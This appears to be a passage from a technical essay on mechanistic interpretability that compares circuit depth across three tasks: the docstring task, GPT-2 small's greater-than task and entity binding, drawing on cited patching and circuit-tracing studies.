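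To study the lookup alone, they gave the definition extra arguments that the docstring skips. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example in which the function's arguments after "self" are "create, option, file, run, client, project", and the docstring describes "file" and then "run". The right answer is "client", which follows "run" in the definition. Counting lines would give "file", and suppressing repeated names would leave "create" as the earliest candidate. On prompts like this, the model picks the right name 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The circuit below therefore covers only one of the methods the model uses on ordinary docstrings, and its line counting could be deeper or shallower than this circuit.

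### Two branches that meet in the last layer

To output "client", the model needs to know that the docstring last described "run" and that "client" follows "run" in the definition. It works these out in separate branches. In the definition:

1. At the comma after "run", head 1.4 attends back to "run" and copies the name to the comma.
2. At "client", head 2.0 attends to that comma and copies the name again. The position of "client" now holds a record that "run" came before it.

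In the docstring:

1. At "run", head 0.2 records that the previous token was "param".
2. At the final "param", head 1.4 uses this record to find "run" and copies that name to the final position. The two heads form an induction pair.

The branches meet at heads 3.0 and 3.6, the argument movers, which act at the final "param". The docstring branch puts "run" into their queries, and the definition branch puts "run" into their keys at "client". The two match, so the argument movers attend to "client" and copy it to the output, as the name movers do in IOI. The match is imperfect, so they attend to every argument in the definition, but about twice as much to the right one.

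The evidence for the definition branch is good. Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the names before "client" in the definition and patched the resulting residual stream into the normal forward pass, one layer and position at a time. The patch did the most damage at "run" before layer 1; at the comma before layer 2; at "client" before layer 3; and at the final "param" after layer 3. The information therefore moves three times, and each move takes a head in a new layer. The position of "run" still mattered somewhat before layer 2. Head 2.0 attends to the last few tokens, not only the previous one, so it may also read the name directly, which would give a shorter route alongside the main one.

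Head 0.2's role is less certain. The corrupted prompts keep the word "param", so patching from them can't reveal a head that records it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes the same limitation for another Python task. Heimersheim and Janiak identified head 0.2 by replacing the earlier "param" in a separate experiment and inspecting where the layer-0 heads attend.

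### What "3 levels of composition" counts

Heimersheim and Janiak describe the circuit as having "3 levels of composition", which matches the number of heads in series in each branch. There are only two connections between those heads. The total also depends on whether we include two more layer-0 heads, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Route | Heads in series | Number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Definition branch | 1.4 → 2.0 → 3.0 or 3.6 | 3 |
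| Docstring branch | 0.2 → 1.4 → 3.0 or 3.6 | 3 |
| Docstring branch, starting from the position head | 0.4 → 1.4 → 3.0 or 3.6 | 3 |
| Definition branch, including the embedding head | 0.5 → 1.4 → 2.0 → 3.0 or 3.6 | 4 |

Head 0.4 supplies information about position. Both "file" and "run" follow "param" in the docstring, so a simple induction head would attend to them equally, but head 1.4 strongly prefers the later one. Swapping the two names' position embeddings barely changed this preference, while swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names reversed it. Head 0.4 gives all earlier tokens a similar match score, so each token's share of attention shrinks as the text grows, which indicates how far along a position is. Head 0.4 runs in parallel with head 0.2, so it adds no serial step to the docstring branch.

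Head 0.5 lengthens a branch. Patching its output changes the logit difference by up to 1.1, but forcing it to attend only to the current token lowers the difference by less than 0.1. It therefore mainly transforms that token's embedding into a form that later heads use. It transforms "run" in the definition before head 1.4 copies the name, so the branch is a chain of four heads, the longest that the model allows.

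GPT-2 small's first MLP plays a similar role in IOI. The docstring chain is at least one component shorter than the IOI chain, whether or not we count these embedding steps, but only the docstring chain uses every layer of its model.

The circuit has fewer functional stages. Head 2.0 copies what head 1.4 has already copied, so together they make one longer copy. If we also count the induction pair as one step, as in the IOI count, each branch has two functional stages. The first puts "run" where the argument movers can use it, and the second matches and copies the answer. If we count the two heads of the induction pair separately, the docstring branch has three stages.

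### Running the branches in parallel

The heads that process the definition have no access to the docstring, because it comes later in the text. They record which name came before each argument, and the docstring later determines which record the model uses. This takes extra work at many positions but no extra serial steps. A person would probably read "run" in the docstring, find it in the definition, then look at the next name. If the model followed that order, the definition heads would need the output of the docstring branch first. The chain would then have five heads (two for each branch and an argument mover) and would not fit in four layers.

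The same saving can be much larger. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied chains of induction steps, in which the result of one lookup becomes the search term for the next. The docstring task resembles a chain of two, from "param" to "run" and from "run" to "client". They proved that a transformer can follow $k$ lookups with

$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

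layers, each with a single head. That is three layers for two lookups and six for sixteen. The models they trained on such chains behaved similarly, with each additional layer roughly doubling the number of lookups that a model could learn. The number of steps in a written-out solution can therefore greatly overstate the depth that a transformer needs.

### One head with two jobs

Head 1.4 appears in both branches, as a previous-token head in the definition and as an induction head in the docstring. Heimersheim and Janiak tested this on short texts with three different words between two copies of the same token. At the second copy, a pure induction head would attend to the first of the three words and a pure previous-token head to the last. When the repeated token was "param", head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the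 few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, it attended only to the start of the text, which they interpret as a sign that the head is inactive.

The current token doesn't fully determine which job the head does. When an equals sign came just before the second comma, the head behaved like an induction head again. This may help with code such as "size=None, files", where the token before the comma is a default value and not the argument's name. Heimersheim and Janiak suspect that other heads influence which job it does. Those heads would have to be in layer 0, so the longest path would still have four heads.

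A head with two jobs can also make a circuit look deeper than it is. A graph with one node per head contains the path 0.2 → 1.4 → 2.0 → 3.0, which has four heads. But head 0.2's record of "param" reaches head 1.4 at the end of the docstring, and head 2.0 reads head 1.4's output at an earlier position, in the definition. Information can't travel backwards through the text, so the record never takes this path. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used a graph of this kind in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* when they tested a search algorithm on the docstring task. They merged the positions to save computing time and noted that the result can't separate the two jobs of head 1.4.

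### How much the circuit explains

The circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak tested has eight heads: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. Head 1.2 contributes a little by making the argument movers attend less to names in the docstring. The researchers replaced the outputs of the other 24 heads with outputs from corrupted prompts and measured how often the model still chose the right name.

| Heads left intact | Correct |
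|---|---|
| Chance | 17% |
| Eight-head circuit | 42% |
| Circuit plus 1.0 | 48% |
| Circuit plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eleven-head version can slightly outperform the full model without being complete, because the full model contains heads that lower its accuracy on these prompts. Without two of those heads, the full model does much better than the circuit. The circuit and the full model may also succeed on different prompts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used only prompts that the full model gets right and replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average outputs. In that test, the eight-head version scored 0.54 and the eleven-head version scored 0.66.

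These tests check which heads belong to the circuit, but a depth count depends on the connections between them. To test the connections, Conmy and colleagues subtracted the highest wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 0.48 in the full model, −0.62 with the eight heads and all 464 of their possible connections, and −1.6 with only the 37 connections that Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed. The proposed connections are therefore not enough to favour the right name on average. The search algorithm needed 258 of the model's 1,377 connections to reach 0.58. It also found heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, which make up the four-head chain, without being given them in advance.

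Other tests suggest that the circuit leaves out relevant parts of the model. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Scores were low when they kept each head only at the positions Heimersheim and Janiak had specified, so the heads probably do relevant work at other positions too. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found no unnecessary connections in the circuit, but it performed worse than the full model, and removing it left some of the information relevant to the task. The missing parts may add more routes, but none can pass through more than four heads.

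### Why did the three-layer model fail?

The three-layer attention-only model couldn't do the task, although a chain of three heads should fit into three layers. The embedding step might explain this, because including head 0.5 makes the chain four heads long. In the discussion below their post, however, Heimersheim and Janiak attributed the failure to coincidence and expected a three-layer model with more heads or a wider residual stream to succeed. Nanda thought the smaller model might have lacked data or capacity, since he had trained these models on only 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python, and their residual stream has just 512 dimensions. The data explanation fits the main finding of *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), that models learn to chain lookups internally only with a lot of training data.

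The three-layer model failed to learn this circuit. It can't have learned line counting well either, because that method also works on ordinary docstrings. A general shortage of data or capacity would explain both failures, but a missing layer would explain the second only if line counting also needs four layers.

Heimersheim and Janiak later found that three-layer models with MLPs can also do the task, so it doesn't require four layers. They had some early success finding similar circuits in these models. But this doesn't show that three serial steps are enough, because a three-layer model with MLPs allows chains of up to six components, two more than the four-layer attention-only model. For instance, an MLP could do the embedding step in place of head 0.5. The three-layer construction by Sanford and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it allows unlimited computation at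 each position, which attention heads alone can't provide.

If a trained model solves a task, its depth is sufficient, but a single shallower model's failure shows only that one training run, with a particular width and dataset, didn't find a solution. To show that a task needs a certain depth, researchers would have to see shallower models fail across many widths, datasets and random seeds, or prove that shallower models can't solve it.

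Such proofs are hard to obtain and hold only under certain conditions. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* rules out one layer only for models below a certain size, defined as the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of numerical precision. Sanford and colleagues showed that the depth required for a chain of $k$ lookups grows with $\log k$, but only if the model's width is limited and a conjecture about parallel computing is true.

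## Greater-than: one comparison spread over four layers

The docstring model has no MLPs, and the known IOI circuit contains only attention heads. In the greater-than task, attention heads fetch a number and MLPs do most of the remaining computation. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tests GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examines which two digits the model predicts next. Any number above 32 is a valid answer. GPT-2 splits most years into two tokens, here "17" and "32", but reads common ones such as 1700 as a single token, so the paper excludes those.

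Their main measure is the probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones. For a start year ending in $s$, with $p_y$ as the probability of the two digits $y$, it is

$$\sum_{y>s} p_y-\sum_{y\le s} p_y .$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences. If all the probability went to two-digit years, about 91% went to valid years and 9% to invalid ones. A model that always predicted "99" would score 100%, so Hanna and colleagues also measured how sharply the probabilities change around the start year. The year just after it was 6.0 percentage points more probable than the year just before it, which shows that the model responds to the start year.

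### Fetching and comparing

The circuit acts at the last token, the second "17", in two steps:

1. Seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) attend back to "32" and bring information about it to the last position.
2. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 use this information to raise the logits of years above 32.

Hanna and colleagues found these components by path patching backwards from the logits, using replacement sentences whose start year ends in "01". A component that normally raises the years after 32 will then raise the years after 01, including some that are invalid for the original sentence. The four MLPs and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. The other six heads acted mainly through MLP 8.

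The paper uses the logit lens to see what each component contributes. This method multiplies a component's output by the matrix that normally turns the model's final vector into logits, which gives a score for every token. The two heads whose scores the paper shows both score the start year itself above every other token in the vocabulary. These heads therefore pass on the start year, and the model still has to work out which years come later. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of those later years.

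The seven heads in this circuit don't feed one another, so its longest path has five components: one head, then MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11. The longest path to the answer in IOI has four, although that count leaves out MLPs. But if the four MLPs in greater-than all do the same job, it has only two functional stages, fetching and comparing, while IOI has three.

Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size and location. Circuits with none of the original circuit's heads, or none of its MLPs, performed very poorly. Once a circuit contained at least one complete route, performance improved with each further component it shared with the original. These results support this division because we would expect them from two stages in series, each made of parts whose contributions add up.

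### A chain or a sum?

The four MLPs could form a strict chain, in which only MLP 11 would affect the logits directly, or a sum, in which each would compute its own share of the answer from the heads' outputs without needing the other MLPs' outputs. Hanna and colleagues tested this by patching an MLP's output first only in the input to the logits (the direct effect), and then only in the input to the later MLPs (the indirect effect).

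| MLP | What the logit lens shows | Drop in performance, direct | Drop in performance, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A pattern centred on the start year itself | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises the years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Raises the years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year | – | None possible |

MLP 8 affects the output mainly through later MLPs, MLP 10 mainly by adding directly to the logits, and MLP 9 about equally in both ways. Some of this trend is unavoidable, since MLP 8 has three later MLPs to act through and MLP 10 has only one.

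The indirect figures may overstate how much the later MLPs depend on the earlier ones, because patching can give the later MLPs conflicting information, which could do more damage than missing information. For example, patching MLP 8 replaces its signal with one for a start year of 01, so MLP 9 receives "32" from head 9.1 and "01" from MLP 8.

These figures also don't establish that any signal travels the whole five-component path. MLP 8's output can reach the logits directly or through any combination of the three later MLPs, so there are eight routes. The indirect patch changes seven of them, and only one of those passes through all three later MLPs. Most of the 39% could come from shorter routes, such as MLP 8 to MLP 9 to the logits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two MLPs act in series, but weaker evidence that four do.

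*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) measured the same links without patching. Its method starts from the logits and divides credit for the prediction among the components that feed each later one. Leaving out layer 0 and the embeddings, which rank high for almost every component, MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9 and the second largest to MLP 10, but only the 27th largest to MLP 11. MLP 10 was the third largest contributor to MLP 11. The strongest links therefore join neighbouring MLPs, which fits a chain better than a sum. However, a component can contribute a lot to another's input without being necessary, and the paper leaves the question of necessity to patching experiments.

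The circuit has two functional stages, fetching and comparing, if the later MLPs mostly amplify a comparison that has already begun. But MLP 8's output centres on the start year and shows no sign of a comparison. If MLP 8 converts the year into a form that later MLPs need, that preparation is a third stage. MLP 11 also seems to limit how long the event can last, which is arguably another operation. Hanna and colleagues concluded that MLPs 9 to 11 compute greater-than together and in steps, but they did not identify what each step adds.

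### Inside MLP 10

An MLP consists of neurons that work in parallel, and MLP 10 has 3,072 of them. Each neuron has an activation that depends on the input, and this activation scales a fixed output vector. Read through the logit lens, the MLP's effect on the score of year $y$ when the start year is $s$ is

$$\sum_i a_i(s)\,w_i(y),$$

where $a_i(s)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i(y)$ is the fixed amount by which that neuron raises or lowers year $y$. A single neuron can make its pattern over the years stronger or weaker, but it can't move the pattern's cutoff from 32 to 57 when the start year changes. No neuron can therefore compute greater-than alone.

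Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron's direct effect separately and found that most hardly mattered. The important ones make crude contributions. One raises the logits of late years, whatever the start year. Another lowers the logits of every year when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century, where few valid answers remain. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

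The formula also implies that an exact comparison would need at least 97 neurons, because start years from 02 to 98 require 97 different step patterns, and none of these is a weighted sum of the others. Once the heads have supplied the start year, these neurons could all act at the same time in one MLP, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku combines partial results from parallel paths when it adds two numbers. The comparison therefore doesn't necessarily need a second MLP.

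Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) repeated the analysis with transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, trained to imitate it using features that are easier to interpret than neurons because only a few are active at once. The main path they traced runs from features in MLP 0 through head 9.1 to features in MLP 10. A handful of the MLP 10 features produce much of the effect. Each responds to a range of start years and makes later years more likely, and their overlapping ranges together cover the century.

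Dunefsky and colleagues compared these features with MLP 10's neurons by keeping only the most important of each. A small number of features preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons did. One feature, number 5315, made performance worse, so the substitute does not separate MLP 10's computation into features perfectly.

Their path has only three components and skips MLPs 8 and 9. It shows that the model has a short route to MLP 10, the part of the circuit with the largest measured direct effect. Because they concentrated on MLP 10, it doesn't show that the longer paths are unimportant. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a similar analysis with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers. That analysis also found relevant features, including some that track whether a number is odd or even, and differences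 from the mechanism that Hanna and colleagues described.

### Do the heads only fetch?

Head 9.1 may do part of the comparing as well as the fetching. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), a study of how GPT-2 small continues sequences, identifies 9.1 as a likely successor head, which turns a number into the next one. If it does the same in the greater-than task, reading "32" would make it output something closer to "33", the first valid answer. That would move part of the comparison into the fetching step without adding a serial step. In the sequence task, however, MLP 9 seems to contribute more than head 9.1 to finding the next number.

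### Tests of the whole circuit

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by feeding the original sentence through its connections and the sentence with the "01" start year through the rest of the model. The score was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the full model's performance. When they swapped the two sentences, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on invalid years than on valid ones. The circuit is therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for these sentences.

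This version of the circuit starts at the heads, but in an appendix Hanna and colleagues traced it back to the tokens. The information the heads copy comes from MLPs 0 to 3 at the position of the start year, with smaller contributions from three heads in layer 0. Each of these MLPs relies on the earlier ones, except that MLP 2 doesn't use MLP 1, so the longest path through them has three MLPs, such as 0, 1 and 3. The longest path through the whole circuit has eight components: three early MLPs, a head and four late MLPs. With the early part specified, the score was 71.5%, almost the same as before.

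Eight components is a third of the 24 that a chain in GPT-2 small can contain, and twice the number of heads in the IOI chain. But the early MLPs mostly seem to turn the token "32" into a form that the heads can copy, and the first MLP probably does something similar in IOI. If we leave such steps out of both counts, greater-than still has two functional stages.

The extended circuit doesn't cover how the heads find the start year. Hanna and colleagues left the queries uncorrupted in their test and did not trace what feeds them. Corrupting the queries and keys together lowered performance by 15%, while corrupting the values disrupted the circuit completely. The part of the circuit that directs attention therefore matters less on these sentences, which all have the year in nearly the same place, but it could contain a longer path.

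Conmy and colleagues ran into the same gap in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* when they turned the circuit into a list of connections. Inputs to the queries would have made up more than half of the list if all had been included, so they kept only those from the early MLPs, which left 262 connections. Their automated search recovered a path through MLP 0, the middle-layer heads and the late MLPs. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the search kept 68 of about 32,000 connections and found all five types of component in the circuit. An independent search therefore gives the same order of steps, but it does not show how many late MLPs have to act in series.

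### The same task with half the layers

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer model trained to imitate the 12-layer GPT-2 small. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares the two models on greater-than and IOI. On greater-than, DistilGPT-2 put 75.0% of its probability on valid years, compared with 85.5% for GPT-2 small. On IOI, it chose the right name only 35.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for GPT-2 small.

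In GPT-2 small, the largest direct contributions to the greater-than answer came from head 9.1 and MLPs 9 and 10. In DistilGPT-2, they came from head 4.1 and MLPs 4 and 5. Head 4.1 attends to almost the same tokens as head 9.1, and their attention patterns have an average correlation of 0.945. If head 4.1 and MLPs 4 and 5 are the whole late part of the DistilGPT-2 circuit, its longest path has three components instead of five. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test the connections between these components, so the path is an inference from where the contributions appear.

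The measure used for DistilGPT-2 doesn't subtract the probability on invalid years, and a model that always favoured late years would do well on it. But restoring the output of either of two early heads in a corrupted run recovered about half the lost performance, so DistilGPT-2 does use the start year, and the comparison evidently doesn't need four late MLPs.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its crucial computations fit into the available depth. This explains the greater-than result well but the IOI result less well, because the IOI circuit's chain of four heads also fits into six layers, and the longest greater-than path in GPT-2 small is no shorter than the IOI one. The number of functional stages predicts the outcome better than the longest path, since a model can merge several MLPs that do the same job more easily than several heads that do different jobs.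 But the evidence covers only two tasks and one pair of models, so the IOI failure could also be an accident of training.

A newer model may also compare longer lists of numbers in parallel. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a Qwen model finds the largest number in a list during one forward pass. At each number, the model adds up representations of all the numbers so far and computes a flag for whether the current one is the largest. The flags don't depend on one another, so computing them for a longer list takes more positions but no more serial steps. How the model then gets the answer from the flags is unknown, and that step could be sequential.

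### Similar prompts and misfires

GPT-2 small uses much the same circuit for other prompts that call for a larger number. When Hanna and colleagues changed the sentence to say that something started in one year and ended in another, the original circuit recovered 98.8% of performance. It recovered 88.9% when the sentence gave a range of prices.

A list of rising years, such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", needed a larger circuit. The original circuit recovered only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. The new heads feed MLP 7, which feeds MLP 8, so the longest path from a head to the logits grows from five components to six. The circuit appears to perform the same operation over one more layer.

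GPT-2 small also uses the circuit when the answer should be a smaller number. If a sentence gives the year in which something ended and the model has to complete the year it started, the model still predicts a larger number. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. In both cases the circuit recovered over 90% of the model's behaviour, so the errors come from the same mechanism as the correct answers. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where a larger number would be right, the model instead repeats "32" and uses a different set of components.

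Hanna and colleagues place this mechanism somewhere between memorising and generalising. It works across different contexts, and the vectors from the heads are ordered by year, which suggests some general representation of number. But removing the dimensions that show this order barely changed performance. Removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The MLPs could instead contain a memorised list of later years for each start year, which the heads select by delivering that year. This lookup would still need two functional stages, because the MLPs can't select a list until the heads have delivered the year.

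## Entity binding: marking pairs in context and looking them up

Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity in a text. If a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the correct answer to where Bob lives is "Bangkok". This pairing exists only in the text, so training can't have stored it in the model's weights, and something in the activations has to link "Bob" to "Thailand". Unlike the greater-than sentences, which contain only one number to fetch, a binding task contains several candidates of the same kind, and the question that determines which one to fetch comes after them.

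### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models mark the members of each pair with a shared binding ID. For example, "Alice" and "France" both carry ID 0, and "Bob" and "Thailand" carry ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up his ID and then finds the attribute with the same ID. The IDs don't depend on which names or countries they mark.

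This account makes two predictions. The first, factorizability, is that the activations at an attribute contain only the attribute and its ID, so replacing them should change the attribute but keep the pairing. The second, position independence, is that the model looks up a matching ID rather than a position in the text, so moving the activations should make no difference.

Feng and Steinhardt tested factorizability in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The experiment works like this:

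1. Run the model on the text about Alice and Bob and save the activations at every token.
2. Run it on a second text with other names and countries, say Carol in Italy and Dave in Peru, and save those activations too.
3. Go back to the first text and overwrite the activations at "France", in every layer, with those from "Italy". Hold the activations at the later names and countries fixed, so that the change can't spread through them.
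4. Ask where Alice lives.

The answer should now be "Rome", because "Italy" brings ID 0 with it. The model behaved as predicted, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the name as well as the country, the model answered questions about the new name with the new attribute, and gave all the options roughly equal probabilities when asked about the old name.

To test position independence, they swapped the position information of the two names, and the answers barely changed. Swapping it for the two attributes had a small effect, which they explain as a general bias toward whatever comes later in the text.

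They also edited the IDs directly. If an ID is a vector that the model adds to the activations, the difference between ID 0 and ID 1 should be roughly the same in every text. They estimated this difference by averaging over many texts and used it to swap the two attributes' IDs. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' IDs as well restored the pairing, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

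The account implies two lookups in series, from the name to its ID and from the ID to the attribute. The capitals task then needs a fact lookup, from the country to its capital. But Feng and Steinhardt studied how the activations store the pairings, not how the model writes them, so their experiments don't establish how many components come before the first lookup. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model. They also found a question-answering task where the model uses a different mechanism, called direct binding.

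### Four groups of heads in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified the attention heads involved in a similar task. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". They worked backwards from the logits with path patching and named the groups A to D in the order they found them, so information flows from D to A:

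1. Group D acts at the first "F" and collects information about the clause it belongs to.
2. Group C acts at the "F" in the final sentence. It attends to the first "F" and copies the information from there (value composition).
3. Group B acts at the last token. It attends to the second "F" and copies the information again (value composition).
4. Group A also acts at the last token. It uses the information in its queries to find "apple" and copies that word into the output (query composition).

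The heads in groups B and C mainly pass on the object's position in the list. When Prakash and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from a text whose answer was in a different position, the model tended to name the object in that position.

The table gives the accuracy after removing a whole group. With every group present, both the full model and the isolated circuit score 66%, and chance is 14%.

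| Group | Heads | Layers | Full model without the group | Circuit without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 8–12 | 58% | 46% |
| C | 20 | 1–13 | 4% | 2% |
| B | 7 | 11–19 | 23% | 2% |
| A | 40 | 14–29 | 19% | 0% |

The circuit has 72 members and a faithfulness of 1.00, measured here as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. Some heads act at several positions and so belong to two or three groups, which means the 72 members are 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024.

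As in IOI, the longest path has four heads and ends with a position signal that steers the heads that copy the answer. The path has three functional stages if we count finding the box's earlier mention, passing on the position and fetching the object separately. Merging all the heads linked by value composition would leave two stages, one long copy and one fetch.

Much of the circuit's performance doesn't seem to depend on the four-head path. Eight of the 20 heads in group C are in layers 1 to 8, and no head in group D is earlier than layer 8, so those eight can't use anything group D writes. Removing group D also lowers the full model's performance by only eight percentage points. The main route may therefore have three heads, although other heads could be compensating for the removal of group D. The counts of three and four heads both leave out the MLPs, which Prakash and colleagues kept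 in the circuit but did not trace.

Goat-7B, a version of the model with further training on arithmetic, scores 82% on the box task. The original circuit alone reaches 73% in Goat-7B. The circuit traced in Goat-7B itself has 175 heads in the same four groups, connected in the same way, so the further training added heads without adding a stage. Group D, for example, grew from 5 heads to 39. Most of the improvement came from group A, the last stage, since copying its outputs from Goat-7B into the original model was enough to match Goat-7B's accuracy.

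### Lookbacks

A model can prepare to answer a question before the question appears in its input. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama-3-70B, an 80-layer model, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

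In a mechanism called a lookback, the model copies the same piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored alongside the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token that will need the payload. An attention head at that token uses the pointer in its query and the address in its key. Because the two match, the head attends to where the payload is stored and retrieves it. A lookback needs both sides of this match to be written beforehand, whereas an induction circuit needs an earlier head to write only the key's side.

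For a question about Carla and her container, the steps are as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry ordering IDs, which encode whether each came first or second in the story.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" holds copies of the IDs of Carla and her container (the address), along with an ordering ID of its own (the payload).
3. By layer 34, the last token holds copies of the IDs of the character and container in the question (the pointer). The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the last token retrieves the drink's ordering ID.
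4. The last token holds this ID in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the ID serves as a second pointer, which leads back to "coffee" and retrieves the word itself.

The ranges indicate where an intervention has an effect, so they overlap and give only the approximate timing.

The first two steps happen at the story's tokens and the last two at the question. As in the docstring circuit, the model prepares a record for every item, although it will use only one. Preparing the addresses in advance doesn't shorten the chain, because the last token can only use what the story's tokens already contained in earlier layers. But the model can write the pointer and the addresses in parallel, so the chain has four stages: marking the items, copying the marks, retrieving the drink's ID and fetching the word.

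The evidence for two separate lookups is strong. Prakash and colleagues took one story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink, and another whose answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activations already contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the coffee story but the wrong answer to both stories. The activations at those layers therefore encode which drink to look up, but not yet the drink itself.

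The longest path may have more than four steps. The interventions replaced activations in the residual stream and did not identify individual heads or MLPs, so each stage could contain several components in series.

A harder version of the task adds another lookback. If the story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should also know what is in her container. The sentence about observing gets its own ID, which later tokens use to retrieve information about the character Bob can see. Replacing the activations at that sentence changes the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer changes it only after layer 31. In between, the answer changes only if both sets of activations are replaced together, as we would expect if the pointer had not yet been matched to its address. Since this lookup finishes just before the last token retrieves the drink's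 ID, it probably adds a serial stage. Prakash and colleagues were less certain about what it retrieves, though their results fit the observed character's ordering ID.

### Three lookups side by side

Most of this evidence comes from texts with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that looking up pairs by position becomes unreliable in the middle. Models supplement it with two other lookups, and an example shows how the researchers separated them. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the last token's activations from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer. Each lookup predicts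 a different result:

- A positional lookup gives "jam", because Ann is in the second pair of the second text and "jam" is in the second pair of the first.
- A lexical lookup searches for the item paired with the name "Ann", which is "ale" in the first text.
- A reflexive lookup uses a pointer to the answer itself, so it finds "pie" wherever that word appears.

In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the positional lookup determined the answer at the beginning and end of a 20-item list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The positional signal in the middle is spread over neighbouring items, while the lexical and reflexive signals each single out one item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, testing all nine on two tasks and two of them on all ten. A formula that combines the three signals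 matched the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

The three signals raise or lower the same logits, so they are parallel routes that make the circuit wider, though the routes may differ in length. In the lexical lookup, the name in the question can serve directly as the pointer, as long as an earlier component has copied the name to the item. The positional lookup first has to identify which pair the name belongs to. The reflexive lookup also needs an earlier retrieval. For "Who loves tea?", the model can't have stored "tea" at the token "Tim", because "tea" comes later in the text, so it has to retrieve a pointer to "Tim" from somewhere else before it can fetch the name. The positional and reflexive routes are each probably one stage longer than the lexical one, but no longer than the two lookups in the earlier accounts.

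### Where binding IDs come from

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to see when such mechanisms develop. One task gives two pairs and then a name, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the right continuation is "tall". After training on varied data, a transformer the size of GPT-2 small relied on binding IDs, and editing them changed its answer 100% of the time. The rate fell to 44% when each token was either always an entity or always an attribute in training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens.

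A network made only of MLPs also reached 100%. It receives the whole text at once and has no attention heads, so it can't look anything up at another position the way a transformer does. How it implements binding is unknown. The study suggests that binding IDs don't inherently require the chain of heads that the transformer circuits above use, but it doesn't add a stage or a parallel route to those circuits.

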